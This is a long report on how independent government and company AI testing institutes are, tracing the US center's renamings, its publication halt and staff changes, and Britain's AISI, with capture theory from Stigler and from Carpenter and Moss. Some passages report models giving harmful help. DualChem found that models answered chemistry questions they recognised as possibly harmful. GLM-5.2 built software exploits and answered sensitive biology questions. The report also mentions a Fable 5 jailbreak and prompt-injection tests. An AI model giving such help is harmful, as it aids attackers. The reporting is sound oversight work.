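# Whether AI institutes run by a government or a company keep their independence

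## What independence means for an AI institute

An AI institute is a standing body that tests artificial intelligence systems, researches their risks or gives advice about them. Governments own some of these bodies. Britain opened one in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025; the United States founded a testing center in 2023 and has renamed it twice. AI companies own others, in the form of safety teams, advisory boards or trusts. A few belong to several parties, such as companies, researchers and civil society groups. All of them produce judgments that may be unwelcome to somebody with power over them, for example that a company's new product helps people break into computer networks or that a minister reassured the public too soon. Independence allows an institute to reach such judgments and publish them.

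### What the institutes do

Much of the work of AI institutes consists of model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves, often done before its release. The government institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and on a few dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none. Public versions refuse many dangerous requests, so testing only those versions shows how well a model refuses and much less about what it could do.

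Institutes also publish their research. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), its first public overview of the field drew on two years of testing in areas from cyber security to the influence of AI on people. The institute also publishes smaller studies. In October 2026 it reported that filtering a protein model's training data works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo the protection.

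The rest of the work is drafting standards and advising officials. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's 2026 name, lists its duties. The center helps industry write voluntary standards, develops testing methods with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It therefore tests companies' products while also writing standards with those companies and arguing for their interests overseas.

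### Why testing depends on permission

Almost no institute has the legal power to demand an unreleased model from its developer. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six systems of AI oversight against criteria from political theory and gave AISI the lowest mark, "failing", for its ability to correct what developers do. AISI cannot compel a company to disclose anything, change a model or hold back a release, and a company can withdraw its cooperation at any time. No rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to give early access. Rost concedes that the ratings are one analyst's judgment, but others describe the legal position in the same way. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found AISI technically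 excellent but still reliant on voluntary cooperation.

Governments have chosen to rely on voluntary testing. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening lines. It asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain powerful models before selected partners receive them. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to require licenses or permits. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Voluntary deals have been faster than legislation. By May 2026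 all five major American developers had agreed to early testing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported, while draft legislation to give the US center permanent legal standing had made no progress.

Testers need no permission when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The main legal exception is the European Union's AI Act, which lets authorities take non-compliant systems off the market, though Rost notes that most member states do not yet have the capacity to enforce it.

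### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is protection written into a law, charter or contract, such as a fixed term for the head or a guaranteed budget. The strongest version is a statutory footing, in which an act of the legislature sets out the body's existence and duties, so that a minister or president alone cannot undo them. A promise that nobody can enforce is not formal independence. In September 2026, for example, the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside assessments and for independent board committees to receive the results. The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", a phrase that appears in Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

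Actual independence is how far a body in practice chooses its work, reaches its findings and publishes them without its owner's permission. It can differ from formal independence. AISI has no statutory basis, since ministers created it by their own decision, yet it publishes a steady stream of technical results. Conversely, the head of a body with a fixed term and a protected budget may still clear every report with the minister's office out of habit or ambition. Formal independence is easy to check by reading a body's charter, but actual independence is much harder to observe because it becomes visible only when a finding would harm the owner's interests. If a body has long published only work that troubles nobody, it may be completely free or it may be carefully censoring itself.

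Redirection and capture both threaten an institute's independence. Redirection happens when whoever controls a body changes its purpose, priorities or output. Capture happens when a body comes to serve the interests of those it should check, or of one party among those it should serve. Protection against one can leave a body open to the other. For example, a law that keeps ministers out of an institute's decisions does not prevent capture if the institute's staff hope to work for the companies they test. The two can also occur together, as when an industry persuades a government to redirect its own institute. They are hard to tell apart inside a company, because the owner makes the products being tested. In a body with several owners, the usual danger is that the richest ends up running it.

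An owner steers an institute through six levers of control.

- Appointments: the owner picks the institute's head and can replace that person with someone more agreeable.
- Money: the owner sets the budget and can cut it, delay it or tie it to particular work.
- Mandate: the owner writes the institute's purpose and can rewrite it, so that some risks drop off the list of subjects.
- Publication: the owner decides which findings come out, when, and after what edits.
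- Staff: the owner controls hiring, pay and dismissal, and through them whether the institute keeps people who can do difficult tests.
- Access to models: whoever holds a model decides which version the testers get, for how long and on what terms.

A government owner usually holds the first five, and the companies hold the last. A government institute therefore has to stay on good terms with both, and it can lose its usefulness even if no minister acts against it. In a company's own safety body, the company holds all six.

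Some ways of controlling an institute are easier to notice than others. In 2026, White House officials pushed out a new director of the US center after four days, and newspapers reported it within weeks. Control over what an institute publishes can go unnoticed. Rozen (2026) writes in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official who announced new government hacking tests in August 2026 gave no immediate details of how the results would be reported. If some of those results are never published, few people will know they exist.

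### Capture, and how to prove it

People have long suspected that regulators end up working for the industries they regulate. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulator of railroads. Olney wrote that the older the commission grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

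The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can grant subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices, and an industry with enough political power will seek these favors. Stigler's main evidence came from the limits that American states put on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Trucks competed best on short hauls, so railroads had most to fear in states where the average rail haul was short. If railroads shaped the rules, those states should have had the tightest limits, and they did. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average rail haul. States with more trucks on farms and better roads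 also allowed heavier loads. The fit was looser for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality could not be distinguished from chance. The plainest case was in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railroad station but only 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but the idea became attached to his name. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think later economists applied it much too freely. Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any rule makes somebody richer, so this method is nearly certain to find capture, whatever the facts. Olney's letter, often quoted as proof, shows only that one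 lawyer with a stake in the matter made a prediction.

Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly, as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They say anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest toward the industry's, and show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, hard enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry counts as proof. Capture varies in degree, from weak, when the public is still better off with the regulator than without one, to strong, when the public would do better to abolish or replace it. They also describe a corrosive kind, in which firms get rules loosened or left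 unenforced. AI institutes mostly make no rules, so the equivalent for them would be fewer tests and softer reports.

The political scientist Philip Wallach, quoted in Democracy Journal, called a definition along these lines "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss accept that theirs may miss real cases. Such a definition is even harder to meet for AI institutes. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that one way to pin down the public interest is to look at the statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, and ask whether policy has drifted from them. AISI and the US center have no founding statute, so their policy can only be compared with their original mandate, which the government wrote and may rewrite.

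Still, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives good reasons to expect trouble in this field: innovation is fast, a few companies have most of the resources, and regulators know far less than the firms and so turn to them for expertise. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked policy experts how AI companies were using such advantages in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European and British groups. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI.

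Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, came up most often, in 15 interviews. One example is arguing that any rule would help China. Lobbying and private meetings came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics through funding and computing power in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in 9. The media came up in 7, as did the prestige of technical experts and executives. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, and few worried about the kind of rules Stigler described, which keep out new competitors.

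These counts record opinions from early 2024, and the interviewer had shown each expert a table of possible channels, which probably brought some of them to mind. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. None said that companies were trying to shape the structure of the governing bodies, though the first government institutes were then only months old. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, take a much darker view and call the influence of AI companies a growing threat to the rule of law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and lawmakers, political donations, and industry jobs for former policymakers among the practices the researchers found. These practices are good evidence that the industry is trying to influence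 policy, but whether a particular institute has changed as a result has to be examined separately for each one.

### Why an owner may want control

Using a lever over an institute is not always an abuse. Voters elect a government partly to decide which risks deserve public money, and a minister has to answer to the legislature for what an institute does with it. A new government that wants more work on cyberattacks and less on biased algorithms is doing its job. If nobody could redirect an institute, it would answer to nobody, and its experts would be settling political questions on which they have no special authority, such as how much risk to accept for more growth. Carpenter and Moss observe that some people regard the repeated choices of elected majorities as the best measure of the public interest. They also suggest that the corrosive kind of capture by industry often comes with a regulator's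 growing independence from the legislature.

A company's directors can also reasonably want the last word on a release, because the company faces the lawsuits if its product does harm, whatever its safety panel advised.

A government's accountability to voters and a company's legal liability both justify a good deal of control over an institute, but not the power to bury its findings. Voters and courts can hold an owner responsible only if they can find out what it knew, so burying a finding removes the check that justifies the control.

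Whether a redirection is legitimate depends more on how the owner acts than on whether the new direction is wise. A legitimate redirection is made in public by a named person who can be asked about it. When the American government changed its center's mandate in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce published the new duties and Secretary Howard Lutnick's reasons for them, so critics could attack both. A legitimate redirection also changes what the institute will study next and leaves finished work alone. New priorities after an election are ordinary politics, but new priorities the week after an awkward test result need explaining. A change that a company under test requested in private raises the question of capture, even if the minister signed it in public.

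An institute's independence depends on whether anyone besides its owner can check its judgments. Secrecy alone is a poor measure of independence, because publishing a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June 2026 order because it has the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for powerful models and decide which models meet it. The federation wants government-sponsored research centers that take no money from developers to assess the models as well.

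Suppression is the hardest of these to detect from outside, and a rule set in advance is more useful than suspicion afterwards. If an institute has committed to publishing at least a summary of every test within a fixed time, a journalist or member of parliament can ask about a missing summary.

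## The US center for AI testing, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and December 2026 the US center had three names. The government rewrote its mandate, removed a director after four days, stopped some of its publications and began to draw its senior staff toward the White House. As far as outsiders can tell, the center kept testing models throughout.

### A testing body inside a standards agency

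In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. It set up a scheme for developers of powerful models to give the Department of Commerce the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists that scheme among the tools that could have revealed the risks that alarmed Washington in 2026.

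The department created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST the following month. NIST does not license AI products or fine the companies that make them, so an institute there could only ask for cooperation. According to *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry by EA Crux Project, Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, the initial budget was $10 million, and more than 280 organizations had joined the institute's consortium by that December. Companies, universities and nonprofit groups worked together in the consortium on testing methods.

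The center has no independence in law, although *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director", who answers to the secretary of commerce, who answers to the president. Congress has passed no law that establishes the center, gives its head a fixed term or guarantees its budget. Officials above the center could therefore make every later change on their own authority.

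The companies controlled access to their models. In August 2024 the institute signed its first voluntary agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and late that year it and its British counterpart tested a model from each company. Neither company had to take part or act on the results.

### A new purpose in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This ended the scheme for collecting test results but did not close the institute, which could then see only what companies chose to share. Kelly left the institute in February.

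The first sign of a new mandate was a revised research agreement that NIST sent to the consortium's members, which the magazine Wired reported in March 2025. The agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members, and NIST asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Nobody had yet announced a change of direction, and the institute still had "Safety" in its name. Its partners learned of the change from the agreement itself, and the public from Wired's report. NIST later renamed the consortium as well, and now describes the consortium's focus as "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on different aspects of measurement and evaluation.

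The government changed the institute openly in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an announcement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute's guidance was voluntary, so it had never had the power to limit anyone. The complaint was aimed more at the previous administration's approach to AI than at anything the institute had done.

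The center still had to test whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. The joint tests of 2024 had already covered hacking and biology. Under its new mandate, the center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" of this kind. According to NIST, it must also assess foreign rivals' models, track how widely people adopt them, and look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence". NIST's list of duties no longer includes fairness or harm to particular groups.

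By 2026 the center described its work largely in terms of American success. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March list five focus areas for the center: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing whether an American model is dangerous fits under secure deployment, but someone who read only the slides might not guess that the center did such testing.

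Under its new mandate, the center published an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, at the end of September 2025. Its job now included comparing Chinese models with American ones, and any weakness it found would embarrass a foreign competitor, not anyone in Washington. Publishing this evaluation is weak evidence of actual independence, because the government had no reason to object. The center did have room to grow in December 2025, when NIST (2025) invited software engineers, AI researchers and specialists in cyber security and biosecurity to register their interest in working there.

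### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, and dropped Burns within days. Accounts differ on who made that decision and why.

MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, summarized Washington Post reporting that the White House forced out Burns, the new director, after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell wrote that the Commerce Department had selected someone else while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department chose Chris Fall, who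 had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the background to both accounts. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

Later reporting fits the Post's version better. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June, also reports that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign a few days into the job, and that some officials attributed this to the feud. Mitchell's sources gave no reason for the change of mind. The Daily Signal also initially reported that Burns would leave the center, then changed the text.

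In either version the owner used its power over appointments, but the Post's version is worse for the center. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned at one of a handful of companies. If a past employer's dispute with the government rules a candidate out, the pool shrinks further. The objection seems to have been to Anthropic in particular, because Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, stayed on as the center's head of AI safety.

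### The missing announcement

In early May the center announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let it test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Later that month the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article arguing for a stronger center, notes that the department gave no explanation. According to Hindustan Times, White House officials had told the center to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI.

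The agreements seem to have survived. At the end of September, NIST still described leading companies as voluntary partners that bring the center their most capable models before release. The White House had used its control over publication to remove news that was already out, so the removal concealed very little. But it showed the staff that they now needed permission to announce their own work.

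### The June 2026 order and the halt to public reports

The order, issued on June 2, set up the voluntary framework for early government access to powerful models and directed agencies to work out how the tests would run. The administration had begun its term promising to leave AI companies alone, but Anthropic's Mythos models, which can carry out cyberattacks, made that position hard to maintain.

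The center already ran voluntary tests before release, and some administration officials complained that the order handed its work to a new group. Three days after the order, the White House released a national security memorandum on AI. According to Hindustan Times, the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the center. The center's mandate had not changed, but others now shared responsibility for its subject.

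Within days officials went further and told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. They included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber security policy from the White House. The same report, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, said that the center was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Asked for comment, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said that the whole administration was working closely together.

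The halt damaged the center's independence more than any other step against it. As a civilian unit, the center had been able to share its findings with the public and with other researchers, and analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. The government also imposed the halt without a public order signed by an official or any published text saying what the center could still release or when the halt would end.

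### Testing without influence: the export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter applying export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company switched the models off for all customers.

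Just Security, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the letter followed concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to get around the model's safeguards. The company replied that the risk was no different from that of models already on the market, and that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

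The dispute was about facts, and the center had staff who could have settled it by measuring how much harmful help the jailbreak gave and comparing Fable 5 with other companies' models. They appear to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it described as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to.

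Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* gives a similar account of who had influence. Lutnick signed the letter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, was the contact for Amazon's concerns. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to the models with foreign governments at a summit. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

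A different part of the Commerce Department handles export controls, so nobody would expect the center to issue them. The center may also have given advice that officials considered and rejected in private. But the halt on publication kept outsiders from learning whether the center's results supported or undermined the shutdown, so they could not use those results to check the decision.

The episode also changed how other companies behaved. OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration. On August 3, five Democratic senators complained of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could cut off American ones without notice. They wanted a process set out in law, MeriTalk reported.

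### What the center could still publish

Despite the halt, on July 17 the center published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) summarizes the 21-page report.

The report is careful work. The center ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, about level overall with an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the center had built and kept private so that no developer could train on it.

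Some findings favored the Chinese model. Publicly known attacks never made it follow instructions hidden in an email or document, and it seemed more robust against such attacks than other downloadable models from China. Its safeguards were uneven. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

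CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also includes test results for American models, for comparison. One test measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 38%. For these capability tests, the center used versions of the American models that had some safeguards switched off and were not available to the public, so the companies were still giving it special access.

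Since the 2025 renaming, the model assessments that NIST has announced by name have dealt with Chinese developers, including two assessments of DeepSeek models and one of GLM-5.2. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, at least some of them of American models, but most assessments of American models remain unpublished. This was largely the case even before the June halt, which made it an instruction.

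### A vacant post and a framework nobody has seen

On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning, three months after taking the job. Axios reported that Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on June 30, would also serve as acting head of the center. A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. But in April a department spokesman had introduced Fall as "the next Director" without calling the appointment temporary. The center still had no permanent director by November.

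A vacant director's post can weaken an institute about as much as a hostile appointment. An acting head who also runs all of NIST has little time to argue for the center in Washington, and a new director would have to accept a job that two people had left within three months.

By early August, according to an Axios report that MeriTalk cites, the White House had met its deadline for completing the testing framework that the June order called for, but it had not disclosed what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. That month members of Congress began to ask why the center's reports had stopped.

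Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration later refused to release key documents about the framework, which sets the rules for the new tests. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross, who had helped stop the center's reports, runs that office.

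### A new name and a new chain of command

On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications. This gave the center its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order, as published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts historical documents, so older reports still carry the name CAISI.

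The change was mostly cosmetic. On its careers page, the center still mentions the seventeen tasks it received under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan and calls them "as important as ever". But its scientists, who need precise terms, must now write "SI systems" for every AI product, however modest, while researchers elsewhere use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people. A president who can dictate the vocabulary of a testing body's reports has minor control over their content.

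A larger change came on October 4, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy across the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and Wiles. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

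Eight days later The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a wish to have the center's leaders closer to where decisions about AI were made. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, in about April.

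By November 8, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government was using its authority over staff to influence the center. Because the arrangement is informal, the center officially remains part of NIST and the organization chart still shows Raman in charge. If a finding disappears, outsiders will not know whether to question Raman, Kratsios or Cairncross.

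If the Commerce official has the date right, the center had in effect come under joint management in the same month it lost Burns. The May removal, the June halt and the October plan would then be steps in a single transfer of control that became public only in stages.

### Work that continued in the autumn

The center still publishes work on methods, so the Associated Press story's claim that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. Under its new name, the center has issued a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and has asked for public comments until February 22, 2027. It has also published advice on preparing for incidents while companies train and test models. Neither document includes results for any company's model.

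Results for American models can still reach the public through a partner. On October 28 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, the first product of its February 2025 research agreement with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 chemistry questions, each of which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

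Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such relationship. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use.

This finding is unwelcome to the makers of those models, and it came out during the halt. However, Scale announced it, and Scale's research lead explained it. Scale also hopes to sell the government more such work, and its head of policy offered to build tests "over and over again" in any area officials care about. This gives Scale its own reasons to be careful about what it publishes, so its reports are not a full substitute for the center's.

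### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gives the center $10 million a year. In 2026 it also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies update their technology. The loan covers two years, so Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Britain's AISI has roughly $80 to $90 million, according to Transformer and one other outlet.

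The yearly sum is the same as the institute's initial budget in 2024, although the models have become far more capable and the duties have grown. Nobody has cut the appropriation, so the government has not openly used money as a punishment. But a two-year loan is a poor basis for hiring scientists, and by the end of September 2026 NIST listed all six of the center's teams, from cyber security to partnerships, as not hiring. The previous December it had been recruiting in most of those fields.

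A small staff and budget also limit what the center can find. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models in mid-2026 list several weaknesses found by Britain's AISI and none found by the American center. The center may have shared some findings with the companies privately, but the published evidence suggests that the British body is more useful.

### The case for closer control

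National security is the best reason to keep test results secret, since the details can help attackers. The center's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, so when officials decide that results are too dangerous to circulate, the work moves to agencies that can handle classified material. The senators who complained in August allowed for some secrecy by asking for a public answer with a classified annex if necessary.

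That reasoning justifies withholding details, but not entire reports. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives hacking scores for three leading American models but no instructions that would help anyone carry out an attack. The government released it six weeks after the order, so someone evidently judged that such scores were safe to publish. It is hard to see why a similar summary of Fable 5 would have been more dangerous in June, when the government had already said publicly that it considered the model a risk.

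Some observers told the Associated Press that moving closer to the White House could bring the center prominence and perhaps more money. The export controls lend this some support, because the center's evaluations had carried little weight while it was inside NIST. But if Cairncross and Kratsios had been helping to manage the center since April, it already had White House attention in June, and the export control decision still bypassed it. Its budget had not increased by November. Critics in the same story fear that officials will soften or suppress findings in deference to the technology industry. So far no reporter has produced an example of an altered result.

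Some of the administration's AI advisers had a separate worry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until early 2026, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. An elected government is entitled to put speed first, but it could still publish what its testers find.

OpenAI supported the center. In June it published a policy proposal that called for giving the center more resources and responsibilities, and it talked with administration officials about preserving the center's power. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, praised the center's sophisticated testing and its relationships with the leading companies. Companies rarely lobby for a stronger examiner, but OpenAI had practical reasons. It had worked with the center since the Biden years. Analysts cited by Hindustan Times thought the new process might disrupt companies'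 release plans if security officials judged a model risky and slowed its deployment. The center is easier for companies to deal with because it is civilian and cannot block a release.

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's lobbying made the center's tests more lenient, which would be evidence of capture. The main change in 2026 was that the center stopped publishing reports, reportedly on instructions from White House officials, while at least one large company argued for continuing them. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is redirection by the center's owner rather than capture. American developers benefit when unflattering results stay private, but that does not show that they asked for the reports to stop.

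Government policy has since moved toward testers the companies choose. In early December the Super Intelligence Force met AI companies to discuss the White House accord of September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee, which will judge whether they keep to the accord, should meet by January 31, 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had asked in November what role government testing plays in such an arrangement.

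Congress may press the same question. A bill introduced in November would require testing before release and assign the reviews to the National Security Agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Democrats won both chambers that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate a range of technology issues, including oversight of AI companies. From January 2027, those chairs will be able to subpoena the center's unpublished assessments.

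## Two British institutes under the same ministers

The American government could redirect its testing center on its own authority because no law protected it. Britain has two public AI institutes with different legal forms. AISI is a unit of a government department, and its head has no fixed term in law. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity. Five universities and a research council founded it in 2015 as the national center for data science, and it later took on AI. Trustees govern it and ministers cannot give them orders, but most of its money is public.

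Peter Kyle, technology secretary from July 2024 to September 2025, changed the direction of both institutes. AISI changed its name and continued to publish. The Turing Institute faced a threat to its funding and a complaint to the charity regulator, and its chief executive resigned.

### A taskforce that became an institute

AISI began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies whose models the institute would most need to see. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them saying that AI was accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security.

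The government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce that year. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, Sunak announced that it would become a permanent institute. Some of the original team are still there, including Nate Burnikell, one of AISI's two directors, who was the taskforce's head of safety, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*.

The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute a wide remit that covered cyberattacks, chemical weapons and the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. It also included harms to society, such as chatbots that promoted "skewed or radical views" or gave biased advice. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak promised to invest in the safe development of AI for the rest of the decade. This political promise did not bind later governments, but the Labour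 government under Keir Starmer kept the institute after Sunak lost the general election in July 2024.

### The renaming of February 2025

On February 14, 2025, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

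In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle justified leaving bias out by saying that the institute's staff were scientists and that deciding what counts as discrimination was a job for politicians. This is a fair argument about who should set the standard, but a weaker one against measuring bias. A scientist can report how differently a model treats two groups of people and let ministers decide whether the difference is acceptable.

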